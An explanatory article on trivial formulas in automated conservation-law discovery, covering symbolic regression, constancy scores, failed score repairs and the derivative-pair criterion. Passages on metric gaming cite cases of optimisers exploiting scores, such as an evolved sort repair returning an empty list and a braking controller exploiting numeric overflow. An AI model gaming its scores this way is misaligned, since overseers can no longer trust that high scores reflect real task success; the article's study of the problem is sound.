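# Trivial solutions in automated invariant discovery as a case of fitness-metric gaming

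## How a program searches for conserved quantities

Automated invariant discovery uses computer programs to find conserved quantities in measurements of a moving system. A conserved quantity is a number that can be computed from the system's state at any moment and stays the same as the system moves, such as the energy of a swinging pendulum with negligible friction. Physicists usually derive these quantities by hand from known equations of motion. The programs instead work from data and return a formula or a trained neural network.

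Many of the formulas that score best in these programs are constant for purely mathematical reasons and carry no information about the system. For example, sin²(x) + cos²(x) equals 1 whatever x measures. *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) identified finding nontrivial invariants as the most prohibitive obstacle to this kind of automated discovery. Programs that optimise a number, including AI systems that run experiments, have a familiar problem of reaching a high score without the result it was supposed to indicate.

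### The oscillator and its invariant

Take a weight on a spring, sliding without friction. Two numbers describe it at any moment: its position x, measured from the point of rest, and its velocity v. Together they make up the *state* of the system, and the path that the state traces over time is its *trajectory*. In units where the mass and the stiffness of the spring both equal 1, the motion follows two equations:

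dx/dt = v  and  dv/dt = −x

The left-hand equation defines velocity. The right-hand one describes the pull of the spring, which grows with the displacement and points back towards the rest position. A weight released at x = 1 with no initial velocity moves as x = cos t and v = −sin t. On a plot of v against x, this trajectory is a circle of radius 1, and x² + v² equals 1 at every point on it. A weight likewise released at x = 2 traces a circle of radius 2, on which x² + v² equals 4.

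So x² + v², which is twice the energy, is an *invariant*, a function of the state that stays constant along each trajectory. It is informative because its value differs between trajectories. Anyone who knows that it equals 4 knows which circle the weight is on and can rule out every state off that circle.

To test a candidate f(x, v) without following whole trajectories, one uses the chain rule, which gives the rate at which f changes as the system moves:

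df/dt = (∂f/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂f/∂v)(dv/dt)

The two partial derivatives form the gradient of f, which points in the direction where f rises fastest. To test a candidate, the program multiplies each partial derivative by the rate of change of its variable and adds the products. The candidate is an invariant when this sum is zero at every state, which means that the gradient is at a right angle to the motion. Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022), in *AI Poincaré 2.0*, state that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. For x² + v², the gradient is (2x, 2v) and the state changes at the rate (v, −x), so the sum is 2xv − 2vx, which is zero for any x and v. The candidate x + v fails because its sum is v − x, which is zero only where position and velocity are equal.

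Many formulas satisfy the condition. Any smooth function of x² + v², such as its cube, satisfies it, and so does the constant 5, because its gradient is zero everywhere. Mathematicians therefore count only functionally independent invariants, meaning those that can't be computed from the others. A system with d state variables has at most d − 1 of them. The oscillator has two variables and one independent invariant.

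How much of the state space the data cover also matters, since a formula may hold steady only because that range is narrow. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* (Adriazola, Kevrekidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a classical theorem that near any state where the system is not at rest, the full d − 1 independent invariants exist, even if the system as a whole conserves nothing of interest. Its simplest example is the system dx/dt = x, dy/dt = y. Every trajectory runs straight out from the origin, so y/x stays constant along it, but no invariant other than a constant covers the whole plane.

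A program that works from measurements has a table of the values of x and v at successive times, rather than the equations of motion. It can estimate the rates of change from the differences between neighbouring rows, or directly measure how much the value of f varies down the table. A score that measures only how little this value changes over the data is a *constancy score*. *From Data to Laws* (2026) lists methods that minimise the variance of f along trajectories as one of the popular classes in the field.

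### Symbolic regression

*Symbolic regression* searches over mathematical expressions, whereas ordinary regression fits the numbers in a fixed expression, such as a and b in y = a + bx. An early symbolic regression program, Patrick Langley's BACON of the late 1970s, already searched for constants. According to Quanta Magazine's *Powerful ‘Machine Scientists’ Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data*, BACON combined columns of planetary data in different ways and could stop when some combination, such as period squared over distance cubed, gave the same number for every planet.

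Most later programs imitate biological evolution. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes a widely available one, PySR, in detail. PySR stores each formula as a tree. The tree for x·x + v·v has seven nodes, with a plus sign at the top, two multiplication signs below it and four variables at the ends. With the default settings from Cranmer's paper, the search runs as follows.

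1. The program generates random small expressions, such as x + 3.2, in 40 separate populations of 1,000.
2. A *fitness function*, or score, gives each expression the number by which the search ranks it. In PySR this number combines the error on the data with a penalty that depends on complexity.
3. Selection takes the form of a tournament. The program draws 12 expressions at random and picks the best of them with a probability of 0.9; otherwise it drops that one and repeats the choice among the rest.
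4. The program copies the winner and mutates the copy: it swaps one operator for another, changes a constant, or inserts or deletes part of the tree. Mutations can in this way turn x·x + v into x·x + v·v. Occasionally it performs a crossover instead, in which two winners exchange branches.
5. The new expression replaces the oldest member of the population.
6. After many such rounds the program simplifies the expressions algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard numerical optimiser.
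7. Throughout, it keeps a list of the most accurate expression found so far at each level of complexity, and copies some of these back into the populations.

Settings differ considerably between programs. PySR performs a crossover about once in a hundred steps, while Schmidt and Lipson's *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations* (2010) sets the probability at 75%. The order of operations can also matter. Cranmer simplifies only occasionally because some good formulas can be reached only through redundant ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but a single mutation turns it into x·x − x·y. In a search with a target to fit, the redundant formula is a poor candidate that may lead to a better one, but it gets a perfect constancy score because its value never changes.

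The program returns a list in step 7 because there is a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Extra terms almost always reduce the error on the data at hand, even if they only fit noise. *DeepPySR* (2026) notes that choosing a single equation by accuracy alone favours the most complex one, while choosing by simplicity alone discards good ones. Most programs therefore return a Pareto front, the set of formulas that no other formula beats on both counts, and let a person choose. Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 program returned about ten equations per system for inspection. The most complex formulas on the front are the riskiest to choose. In an example in *Complexity Measures for Multi-objective Symbolic Regression* (2021), the largest formulas had test errors too large to fit on the chart. The measure of complexity is itself partly a matter of convention. PySR counts nodes by default but lets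 the user change the rule, since a function familiar to a particle physicist may look bizarre to someone who studies fluids.

Some symbolic searches don't use evolution. Liu and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known and test formulas in order of increasing complexity. Their program checks the gradient condition at ten test states and discards a formula as soon as it misses by more than a small tolerance. This search found formulas for 16 of the 20 conserved quantities in their test systems. One of the four it missed concerns the orientation of a planet's orbit, and its formula was too long for the search to reach.

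A neural network can also replace the formula. It takes in the state and returns a single value, which depends on thousands of adjustable numbers. Software can compute the gradient of that value directly, and training adjusts the numbers until the gradient is perpendicular to the motion at the sampled states. Adriazola and colleagues measure the deviation from perpendicular by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradient and the motion. They use the angle rather than the raw dot product because training could otherwise reduce the loss by shrinking the network's output towards zero. In one of their tests, on the frictionless oscillator, the loss stayed small as they widened the region of states. Ha and Jeong (2021), in *Discovering conservation laws from trajectories via machine learning*, train a network on grouped trajectories without any prior knowledge of the system. The drawback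 of all these methods is that a trained network does not come with an equation that a physicist can read.

### A search without a target

In its usual form, symbolic regression has a target. Suppose the table for the oscillator includes a column of measured accelerations, and the task is to express them in terms of x and v. The score of a candidate f is then its average squared error,

(1/N) Σ (f(xₙ, vₙ) − aₙ)²

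where aₙ is the acceleration in row n. The formula −x matches every row. The formula sin²(x) + cos²(x) predicts an acceleration of 1 throughout and fails at once, because the accelerations vary and the candidate has no influence on them.

A search for invariants has no such column. Nobody has recorded x² + v² for each row, and anyone who had would already know what the system conserves. Schmidt and Lipson draw the line in the vocabulary of machine learning: ordinary symbolic regression is supervised, with a label for every data point, and the search for an implicit relation is unsupervised. The obvious substitute is the variance of the candidate,

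(1/N) Σ (f(xₙ, vₙ) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the average of f over the table. The two expressions look almost alike, but the quantity after the minus sign now comes from the candidate and not from a measurement. A formula can match its own average for any reason at all, including reasons that have nothing to do with springs.

Trivial solutions remain a problem when the target is fixed at zero and a formula is rewarded for staying close to it on every data point. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Symbolic Discovery on Unsupervised Data* that degenerate solutions such as x − x are densely distributed among the expressions a program can build. A random search is therefore likely to find one long before it finds a law.

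### Metric gaming, overfitting and program errors

*Metric gaming* here means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designer wanted it to track, whether or not the gaming is intended. The following descriptions of two related terms also mention no motive. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term in its title as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes reward hacking as good performance on a proxy reward together with poor performance on the true one.

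An evolutionary search can exploit a flaw in its score without understanding it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects dozens of cases from researchers who had evolved programs, robots and simulated creatures. In one, an evolutionary program had to repair faulty sorting code, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) explains that a procedure can concentrate on a score's mistakes simply by keeping whatever scores highest. Likewise, in the seven steps above, if x − x turns up by chance and scores well, it wins tournaments and its copies spread, even though no part of the program represents the oscillator or the difference between a law and an identity.

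Overfitting also produces a good score without a good result, but for a different reason. An overfitted formula fits the noise in one sample, as when a long polynomial passes through twenty noisy readings and misses the twenty-first. The usual remedy is *held-out data*, which the researcher keeps from the search and uses only to check its result. Held-out data cannot expose a trivial formula. As Schmidt and Lipson point out, sin²(x) + cos²(x) − 1 is zero at every point, inside the dataset or outside it, so new measurements will always confirm it. A preference for short formulas reduces overfitting because overfitted formulas tend to be long, but it does not exclude a trivial formula such as the constant 5, which has a single node and is therefore as short as a formula can be.

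A program error occurs when code fails to compute what its author specified. Lehman and colleagues distinguish these errors from badly chosen scores. In one such error, an evolved controller for braking aircraft applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which gave the controller a perfect score for gentle braking. Correct arithmetic would remove that exploit, but it would not affect sin²(x) + cos²(x), whose variance really is zero.

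The border between a gamed score and a software bug is not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues count exploited simulator bugs as specification gaming, reasoning that the designer wrongly assumed the simulator was faithful. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, treats gamed training signals and broken environments under separate headings but describes its categories as somewhat overlapping. For a formula with a score attached, a practical check is to calculate the score by hand. If the result matches the program's output, the fault lies in the choice of score, so debugging will not find it.

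## Trivial invariants and why a constancy score rewards them

A *trivial invariant* is a formula that passes a test of constancy but carries no information about how the system moves. Trivial invariants stay constant for different reasons, so a check that catches one kind can miss another. Other candidates carry some information, but less than a new conservation law should, because they hold only in the range the data cover or repeat a law the program has already found.

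### Formulas that are constant by construction

An identity has the same value whatever numbers replace its variables. Besides sin²(x) + cos²(x), Schmidt and Lipson's 2009 paper gives the example x + 4.56 − xy/y. The y cancels, then the two x terms cancel, leaving 4.56. Evaluating an expression at states unrelated to the data exposes an identity. At x = 3 and v = 17, x² + v² changes to 298, while an identity keeps the value it had on the data.

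A formula with the right shape can also become trivial when a program tunes its constants. Kuang and colleagues explain that if the score rewards values near zero, the program can multiply any expression by 0 or divide it by an extremely large number. Their example is a hyperbola, C₁x² − C₂y² − C₃ = 0. Even if the search has found this form, an optimiser that only minimises the size of the left-hand side can set all three constants to zero.

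Near-constants vary, but too little to affect the score noticeably. One example, from Schmidt and Lipson's 2010 chapter, is 1/(1000 + x²). As the weight on the spring swings between x = −1 and x = 1, this formula stays between 0.000999 and 0.001. Testing it on random states from the same range would reveal little, because it barely changes anywhere in that range. A much wider range would reveal the variation, since the value at x = 100 is about an eleventh of the value at x = 0.

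The direction of the gradient is a better test because it does not depend on how large the function's values are. The gradient of 1/(1000 + x²) always lies along the x axis. Over one full swing, the squared cosine of the angle between this gradient and the motion averages 1/2, the same as for a direction picked at random, whereas an exact invariant gives 0. This near-constant therefore does no better than chance on the angle-based loss that Adriazola and colleagues use to train their networks.

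A large offset can make a formula look constant if the score divides the spread of the values by their average. A designer might prefer this score to variance because it is independent of scale, whereas multiplying any formula by 0.001 cuts its variance by a factor of a million. The variance of 1000 + x is the same as the variance of x, but on the new score 1000 + x looks almost perfectly constant, since it varies by 1 part in 1,000 around its average. Subtracting 1000 and scoring the formula again shows that the offset caused the good score. One of the 2009 examples, 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²), combines a small variation with an offset and does well on both scores. A normalised score like the one in *From Data to Laws*, which divides the variation within trajectories by the variation between them, gives no advantage to rescaling or to an offset.

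### Relations that hold only where the data lie

Some formulas hold only under the conditions of the experiment. In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson found several of these in experiments with a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. Their program produced conservation of angular momentum when it was given only recordings of fast, chaotic motion. Gravity keeps changing the angular momentum, but its effect is small at high speed, and the formula is simpler than the exact energy law. The program produced small-angle approximations, such as x in place of sin(x), and energy terms that ignore the coupling between the two arms when it was given only slow swings. When the researchers combined the two kinds of recording, the program found the exact energy laws after several hours of computation.

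A missing building block can have a similar effect. Without sine and cosine, the same program described a single pendulum by ω² + k₁θ² − k₂θ⁴, where θ is the angle, ω the angular velocity, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The two θ terms come from the series expansion of the cosine. The truncated series differs from the cosine by about 0.00002 at an angle of 0.5 radians, but by 0.86 at 3 radians, when the pendulum is almost upside down.

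The length of the recording matters too. Liu and colleagues trained a network on an oscillator with friction, and at a damping coefficient of 0.01 the network's conservation loss almost vanished. It had learned a function equivalent to the distance r = √(x² + p²) from the rest point, where p is the momentum. Friction steadily reduces this distance, so r is not conserved. But with damping this weak, the squared cosine between the gradient of r and the motion never exceeds about 0.0001, which is easy to mistake for an error in training. Over 16 swings r falls by about 40%, so a long recording would clearly show the decline.

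On a very short recording, even the position of the frictionless weight looks constant. Within 0.1 time units of the turning point at x = 1, the position changes by only 0.005, so the candidate f = x has a variance of about two millionths.

In an extreme example from a Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Functions*, Ruijter (2017) fits a straight line to the data around each point, writes each line as Lᵢ = 0 and multiplies all the Lᵢ together. The product is zero at every data point and, after rescaling, its gradient there also has the right direction. The formula only memorises the data, so it is overfitted rather than trivial. A limit on length rules it out because it needs one factor per point.

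The general test for relations of this type is to collect data under different conditions, but it can only cover conditions that the experimenter thinks of and can produce. Schmidt and Lipson point out that human scientists have the same difficulty, and that many published invariants have turned out to be coincidences.

### Local invariants and the flow-box theorem

A local invariant is exactly constant along every stretch of trajectory inside some region, but need not extend to the whole state space. The classical theorem from which Adriazola and colleagues start, the *flow-box theorem*, explains why such functions exist near any ordinary state. It applies to a system with n state variables whose rates of change depend smoothly on the state. "Ordinary" means that at least one of these rates is not zero, so that the system is not at rest. Around any such state there is a region, possibly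 a very small one, in which new coordinates y₁, …, yₙ turn the equations of motion into

dy₁/dt = 1  and  dy₂/dt = … = dyₙ/dt = 0

In these coordinates, the trajectories are parallel straight lines. The coordinate y₁ measures how far the state has moved along its line, and the other n − 1 coordinates identify the line. A state stays on its line while it is inside the region, so each of y₂, …, yₙ is an invariant there, and none of them can be computed from the others.

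The theorem makes no assumption about energy or friction, and it also holds for chaotic systems. Data from a small enough region around an ordinary state are therefore always compatible with n − 1 independent invariants. Adriazola and colleagues emphasise that finding them there reveals nothing special about the system.

Two separate weights on springs show how a local invariant can break down. Together they have four state variables, two positions and two velocities, so near an ordinary state there are three independent invariants. Two of them are the energies of the weights. The third compares their timing. Each weight moves around a circle in its own plot of velocity against position, and its angle on that circle grows steadily:

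φ₁ = ω₁t + a  and  φ₂ = ω₂t + b

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the two frequencies, and a and b are the starting angles. The combination ω₂φ₁ − ω₁φ₂ equals ω₂a − ω₁b, which contains no t and so never changes. But a program has to compute each angle from position and velocity, and that angle jumps back by 2π after every full turn, so the combination jumps too. If the frequencies are equal, the cosine of φ₁ − φ₂ stays constant, because a jump of 2π does not affect it. Liu and colleagues note that a third conserved quantity exists whenever the ratio of the frequencies is a rational number. If the ratio is irrational, no smooth function can remove all the jumps, and only the two energies remain valid everywhere.

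One can expose a local invariant by enlarging the region and checking whether the formula still holds. Adriazola and colleagues did this with a system whose trajectories all run straight out from the origin, for which y/x is a local invariant. They trained networks on squares centred on the point (2, 0). The loss stayed small when the squares extended 1.5 or 1.9 units from the centre in each direction. When they extended 2.1 or 2.5 units, they contained the origin, and a patch of high loss appeared there.

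The transition is less clear in more complicated systems. The Hénon–Heiles system, a standard model of a star's orbit in a galaxy, has four state variables and a parameter ε. It has two global conservation laws at ε = −1/3, but only energy is conserved globally above that value. Adriazola and colleagues recovered three invariants in small boxes around an ordinary state and lost the third when the box reached a state of rest. However, the second candidate kept a small loss in every box they tried at ε = −0.3 and −0.2, although no second global law exists at those values. The difference became clear only at ε = −0.1.

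With the double pendulum, the third candidate failed even before the box included the state of rest, and the second got gradually worse as the box grew. The loss for the true energy also rose in larger boxes, because the network had more to learn, so the researchers used that loss as a baseline for the other candidates. Failing this test is good evidence against an invariant, but one that passes might still fail in a larger box.

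### Correct but redundant results

Some results hold everywhere but add nothing new, such as the square of x² + v² once a program has found x² + v². They are not trivial in the sense used here, because each would be informative on its own, but they inflate the total when someone counts discoveries.

Redundancy can be hard to see. When the two weights have equal frequencies, with mass and stiffness 1, the quantities E₁ = ½(x² + pₓ²), E₂ = ½(y² + p_y²) and K = xy + pₓp_y are all conserved. So is L = xp_y − ypₓ, which has the form of an angular momentum. A list of four laws looks impressive, but a system with four state variables has at most three independent ones. Multiplying out the terms gives

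L² + K² = 4E₁E₂

so the other three quantities fix L except for its sign.

A program can detect this without algebra. Liu and colleagues compute the gradients of all the laws found so far and accept a new formula only if its gradient adds a direction that no combination of the earlier gradients can produce. The same rule excludes exact identities, because their gradient is zero. Adriazola and colleagues build a similar requirement into training by dividing the loss of each new network by a factor that approaches zero as the network's gradient becomes dependent on the earlier ones.

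### Attempts to repair the score

In their 2010 chapter, Schmidt and Lipson describe how they tried to make a simple score work by adding one requirement after another. They wanted to find an equation f(x, y) = 0 that holds for a given set of points, such as points on a circle. Searching for an invariant on a single trajectory has the same form, because if x² + v² equals 4 along the trajectory, then x² + v² − 4 = 0 holds at every point on it.

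They began with the squared distance of f from zero, averaged over the data. Evolution almost immediately converged on formulas like x − x.

Next, they simplified each candidate symbolically and rejected it if the result was zero. The search then found identities that their simplification routine did not reduce to zero, such as (x − 1) − (x² − 2x + 1)/(x − 1) and 1 − sin²(x) − cos²(x). Adding more rules did not help, because evolution always produced identities too complex for the rules to simplify. Another of their examples, cos²(x³) + sin²(x³) − 1, suggests why. Any expression can replace x³, so a single identity has unlimited variants.

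The third attempt rewarded formulas that are not zero away from the data. This kept expressions that always equal zero from earning the reward, but near-constants still could. The search found formulas such as 1/(1 + x²), which is never zero but gets arbitrarily close to it when x is large. When the score used the value of f at a random point away from the data, 1/(100 + x)² succeeded. It is about 0.0001 near the origin and grows without limit near x = −100. Ruijter describes the general pattern as a spike near the test point and values close to zero everywhere else.

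Two stricter requirements failed for the opposite reason. Schmidt and Lipson found that they constrained the equations too much. One required f to grow with distance from the data, and the other required f to have a non-zero derivative where it equals zero. Good descriptions of a circle of radius 4 can violate either one. For example, (x² + y² − 16)/(1 + (x² + y²)²) is zero only on the circle but shrinks towards zero far away from it. The formula (x² + y² − 16)² is also zero only on the circle, but its first derivatives in x and y are zero there too.

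Finally, they solved each candidate equation numerically and measured how far the data points were from the nearest solution. This was slow, and many candidates have no solution. For example, 1/x² never reaches zero, so the solver never converges. They then looked for the point near each data point where the absolute value of f was smallest. They added the distance between the two points to the absolute value of f at that minimum, and capped the search for candidates without such a minimum. This version could find simple lines such as x + y = 0, and it found the unit circle once, but not repeatably.

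Most runs got stuck on formulas that fitted only part of the data. A typical one was 1/(x + a) − b − y = 0, a curve that drops steeply and then levels off, much like the left and bottom sides of a circle. Evolution rarely turned these into formulas that also fitted the top and right sides.

In the final comparison, the direct methods did not find the equation of the circle in any of 20 one-hour trials. Their best result was a/(x² + b) − y − c = 0, a bell-shaped curve. It has only one y for each x, so it can follow the top or the bottom of the circle but not both. A search using a score based on derivatives found the equation in all 20 trials, each in under a minute.

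*OccamNet* (2020) describes a similar series of repairs to its neural network, which samples formulas and raises the probability of those that fit. The first repair penalised every formula that a computer algebra package could simplify. But tuning the constants produced formulas such as x^0.0001, which is practically 1 but which the package does not simplify. A second penalty was therefore added for constants that make an operation almost pointless, such as multiplication by 1.001.

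The network then began using the flat parts of ordinary functions. For example, cos(x/2) stays fairly close to 1 for x between −1 and 1. The designers listed the values around which the outputs of certain functions tend to cluster, such as 1 and −1 for the cosine, and penalised formulas whose average output was too close to them. So many formulas now carried penalties that undefined ones, such as c/(x − x), became more probable, because the program had skipped them without penalty. The designers then penalised those too.

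With these repairs, OccamNet found the unit circle in all 10 trials, taking 153 seconds on average. Repairs can therefore succeed where Schmidt and Lipson's failed, at least on small problems with a fixed set of functions. But the rules are specific to those functions. The list of clustering values covers squares, cubes, other powers, sines and cosines. A function outside the list, such as the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out towards 1 and −1, would need its own entry.

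*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) proposes a much shorter rule to stop an unrestricted search for f(x, y) = 0 from returning 0 = 0. The rule accepts only functions that depend on at least two variables, so that neither partial derivative is zero. It excludes every exact identity but still allows 1/(1000 + x² + y²), which hardly changes even though it depends on both variables.

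### Why a search finds trivial formulas first

Trivial formulas are common among the shortest expressions, which a search usually tries early. The table counts them for the frictionless oscillator. It covers every expression tree of up to seven nodes (the size of x·x + v·v) that uses only x, v, addition, subtraction and multiplication.

| Nodes | Formulas | Equal to zero for all x and v | Non-constant invariants |
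|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 144 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 2,160 | 172 | 2 |

The two invariants in the last row are x·x + v·v and the same sum in reverse order. A population of 1,000 formulas drawn uniformly from the whole table would contain on average 79 trivial formulas and 0.9 copies of the law. A richer set of building blocks makes trivial formulas even easier to reach, because division allows x/x and constants allow single-node solutions such as 5.

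Larger expressions have many more duplicates. In *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024) generated all expressions of up to ten nodes in one variable, with free constants and six operations. Simplification left 80,407 distinct expressions, with about 50 trees for each, and the number of trees per distinct expression grew exponentially with the length limit. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) cites a finding that only around 40% of the expressions an evolutionary search visited were unique.

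This duplication produces many trivial formulas because the difference between any two versions of the same function is zero. A function that can be written in 50 ways yields 2,500 such differences, counting both orders and each version minus itself. A simplification routine would have to recognise all of them as zero.

A true law can also be written in more than one form, and researchers disagree about whether this duplication helps or hinders evolution. Kronberger and colleagues cite Ebner's argument that the search is more likely to reach a good formula if many versions of it exist. They also cite experiments by Hu, Banzhaf and Ochoa with evolved programs for logical functions, in which outcomes that many programs could produce were easier to find. If the same holds for formulas, zero would be easier to find than the law, because it has 86 times as many versions among the seven-node trees.

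Simple constancy scores don't correct this imbalance. The next table shows two such scores for a recording of complete swings, with the weight released at x = 1 and random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both position and velocity. Lower is better for both.

| Candidate | Variance | Standard deviation divided by average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| sin²(x) + cos²(x) | 0 | 0 |
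| 1/(1000 + x²) | 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00035 |
| 1000 + x | 0.5 | 0.0007 |
| x² + v² | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| x² (not an invariant) | 0.125 | 0.7 |

The true law, x² + v², ranks fourth by variance and fifth by the relative score. Measurement errors worsen both scores because the law's value depends on the measurements, whereas the values of the identities do not. With perfect data, the law would also score zero and tie with the constant 5, and any preference for short formulas would break the tie in favour of the constant.

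The law may also contain a constant that the program has to fit. Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 3 instead of 1, so that the invariant is v² + 3x². For a candidate v² + cx² on perfect data, the variance is (c − 3)²/8, which is 0.00125 at c = 2.9. To match the variance of the near-constant 1/(1000 + x²) in the table, the program would have to get c right to within one millionth. The near-constant doesn't need this precision, because any large number can replace the 1000.

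The score also doesn't reliably improve as a formula gets closer to the law. With a stiffness of 1 and perfect data, x·x has a variance of 0.125. Adding v raises the variance to 0.625, and changing v to v·v then lowers it to zero. An evolutionary search that takes this route must keep a formula that scores worse than its parent, while x − x is available from the start with a perfect score.

Experiments by Kuang and colleagues help separate the effect of the score from the effect of having so many trivial candidates. They tested an evolutionary search and a reinforcement learning search on randomly generated equations and on equations adapted from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. They ran each search once with a plain closeness-to-zero score and once with a repaired score, which rejects formulas that are unaffected when random numbers replace one of the variables. No combination recovered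 any equation to a similarity of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and the repaired score still led to almost trivial formulas.

Kuang and colleagues then replaced the search with a neural network trained on generated pairs of datasets and equations. The network proposed the form of an equation directly from the data, leaving only the constants to fit. Even with the plain score, this method reached a similarity of 0.99 on 40.0% of the generated equations and 61.5% of the physics equations. The repaired score raised these figures to 45.0% and 71.8%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better candidates rather than from the better score.

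The comparison is somewhat biased against the repaired score in the two conventional searches. The researchers say that wrong but non-trivial formulas tend to rate lower on their similarity measure than simple trivial ones. That could explain why average similarity fell when they introduced the repaired score, but not why neither search found the right equations.

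## The derivative-pair criterion in two variables

After scoring formulas by their values failed, Schmidt and Lipson scored the formulas' derivatives. In their 2009 paper, they propose that a real conservation law should predict how the parts of a system change relative to one another. A recording of the weight on the spring shows how much the position x changes for each unit of change in the velocity v. If x² + v² describes the motion, it should imply the measured ratio at every state, whereas the identity sin²(x) + cos²(x) implies no ratio.

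### The implied slope and the score

Suppose that f(x, v) keeps its value while the state moves by a small step (dx, dv). Then

(∂f/∂x) dx + (∂f/∂v) dv = 0

and rearranging gives

dx/dv = −(∂f/∂v)/(∂f/∂x)

This is the *implied slope* of the candidate. The data also have a slope, Δx/Δv, the rate of change of x divided by the rate of change of v. The *derivative-pair criterion* compares the two slopes in every row of the table. The 2009 paper omits the minus sign from its formula for the implied slope. *Comprehensive Learning Gene Expression Programming for Automatic Implicit Equation Discovery* (Chen, Zhong and Tan, 2018) includes it, as the derivation requires.

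The score is the mean logarithmic error with its sign reversed, so that higher is better and a perfect match scores zero:

−(1/N) Σ log(1 + |Δxₙ/Δvₙ − δxₙ/δvₙ|)

Here Δxₙ/Δvₙ is the slope in row n of the data and δxₙ/δvₙ is the slope the candidate implies there. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) explain in *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* that slopes can become very large where a denominator approaches zero. The logarithm keeps a few such rows from dominating the average. An error of 1,000 in the slope adds only 6.9 to the sum.

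With two variables, the derivative-pair criterion is the gradient condition for an invariant, written as a ratio. A constant satisfies the gradient condition, but it makes the ratio 0/0, which cannot match any value.

The ratio of the rates of change is harder to measure than the value of a variable. Suppose position readings have random errors of 0.01 and the rows are 0.01 time units apart. At a velocity of 0.8, the position changes by 0.008 between rows, but the error in the measured change is about 0.014. Schmidt and Lipson therefore fit a smooth curve to each reading and its neighbours and calculate the rates of change from it.

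### Candidates for the oscillator

At x = 0.6 and v = 0.8, the equations of motion give dx/dt = 0.8 and dv/dt = −0.6, so the data slope is 0.8/(−0.6) = −1.333. For x² + v², the partial derivatives with respect to x and v are 1.2 and 1.6, so the implied slope is −1.6/1.2 = −1.333, which matches the data exactly. The near-constant 1/(1000 + x²) does not depend on v, so its implied slope is 0, and the error of 1.333 adds log(2.333), or 0.85, to the sum.

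The table gives the same slopes for other candidates and their average scores over complete swings with perfect data. The last column reverses the sign of the data slope, a variant that Schmidt and Lipson also used.

| Candidate | Implied slope at x = 0.6, v = 0.8 | Score | Score with the sign flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² + v² | −1.333 | 0 | −1.32 |
| 1/(1000 + x²) | 0 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
| 1000 + x | 0 | −0.93 | −0.93 |
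| x + v | −1 | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| v² − x² | 1.333 | −1.32 | 0 |
| 5 | 0/0 | undefined | undefined |
| v | −1/0 | undefined | undefined |

The candidate 1000 + x, which looked almost constant when the score divided the spread by the average, now scores exactly as badly as x, because the added constant disappears on differentiation. A constant factor multiplies both partial derivatives and cancels in their ratio, so shrinking a formula towards zero no longer helps. More generally, replacing f with any smooth function g(f) multiplies both derivatives by g′(f), which also cancels wherever it is not zero. The formula 1/(1000 + x² + v²) barely varies, but it correctly gets a perfect score because it is a function of the energy. The cube of x² + v² gets a perfect score for the same reason, so the criterion does not remove redundant versions of a law.

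The cancellation also means the score cannot determine an additive constant. For points on a circle of radius 4, x² + y² and x² + y² − 16 score the same, so the radius has to be estimated from the average value of x² + y² over the data.

Errors in a formula's constants affect its derivative score, but they hurt a candidate far less than they do under variance. For the spring of stiffness 3, the candidate v² + cx² could match the near-constant 1/(1000 + x²) on variance only if c were almost exact. On the derivative score, the candidate beats the near-constant for any c above 1.5, and at c = 2.9 it scores −0.06 against −0.68. A search can therefore keep a formula of the right shape and improve its constants later.

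Ruijter proves that matching slopes leads to a formula that stays constant. If the candidate's gradient differs from the true relation's gradient by less than ε everywhere on the curve, then the candidate's value changes by less than ε times the length of the path. Small gradient errors can therefore add up to a noticeable drift only over a long path.

Slopes are an awkward measure of direction when the curve runs nearly parallel to an axis. In one of Ruijter's examples, two gradients point in directions about 5 degrees apart, yet the ratios of their components are about 22 and 7. The reciprocals of these ratios differ by only about 0.1. One of Ruijter's variants of the score calculates both differences and keeps the smaller. A score based on the angle between the gradients avoids the problem, and in Ruijter's tests it did much better than one based on squared differences in slope.

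### The flipped sign and the Lagrangian

The formula v² − x² is not conserved, since it rises from −1 to 1 and falls back twice in every full swing. It still gets a perfect score when the sign is flipped, because its implied slope is v/x, the exact negative of the slope in the data.

In physics, the formula v² − x² is twice the oscillator's *Lagrangian*, from which physicists can derive the equations of motion. The Lagrangian is the kinetic energy, ½v², minus the potential energy, ½x², while the oscillator's energy is the sum of the two. Schmidt and Lipson regard finding the formula as a success. They write in 2009 that they are looking for any law the system obeys, constant or not, and present the ability to find Lagrangians as an advantage of the criterion.

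Their reason for allowing the flip is less convincing. In the supplement, they describe the data as a cloud of short line segments and argue that only the line matters, not its direction. But reversing the direction of travel along a line changes the sign of both dx and dv, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Changing the sign of the ratio gives a different line, the mirror image of the first.

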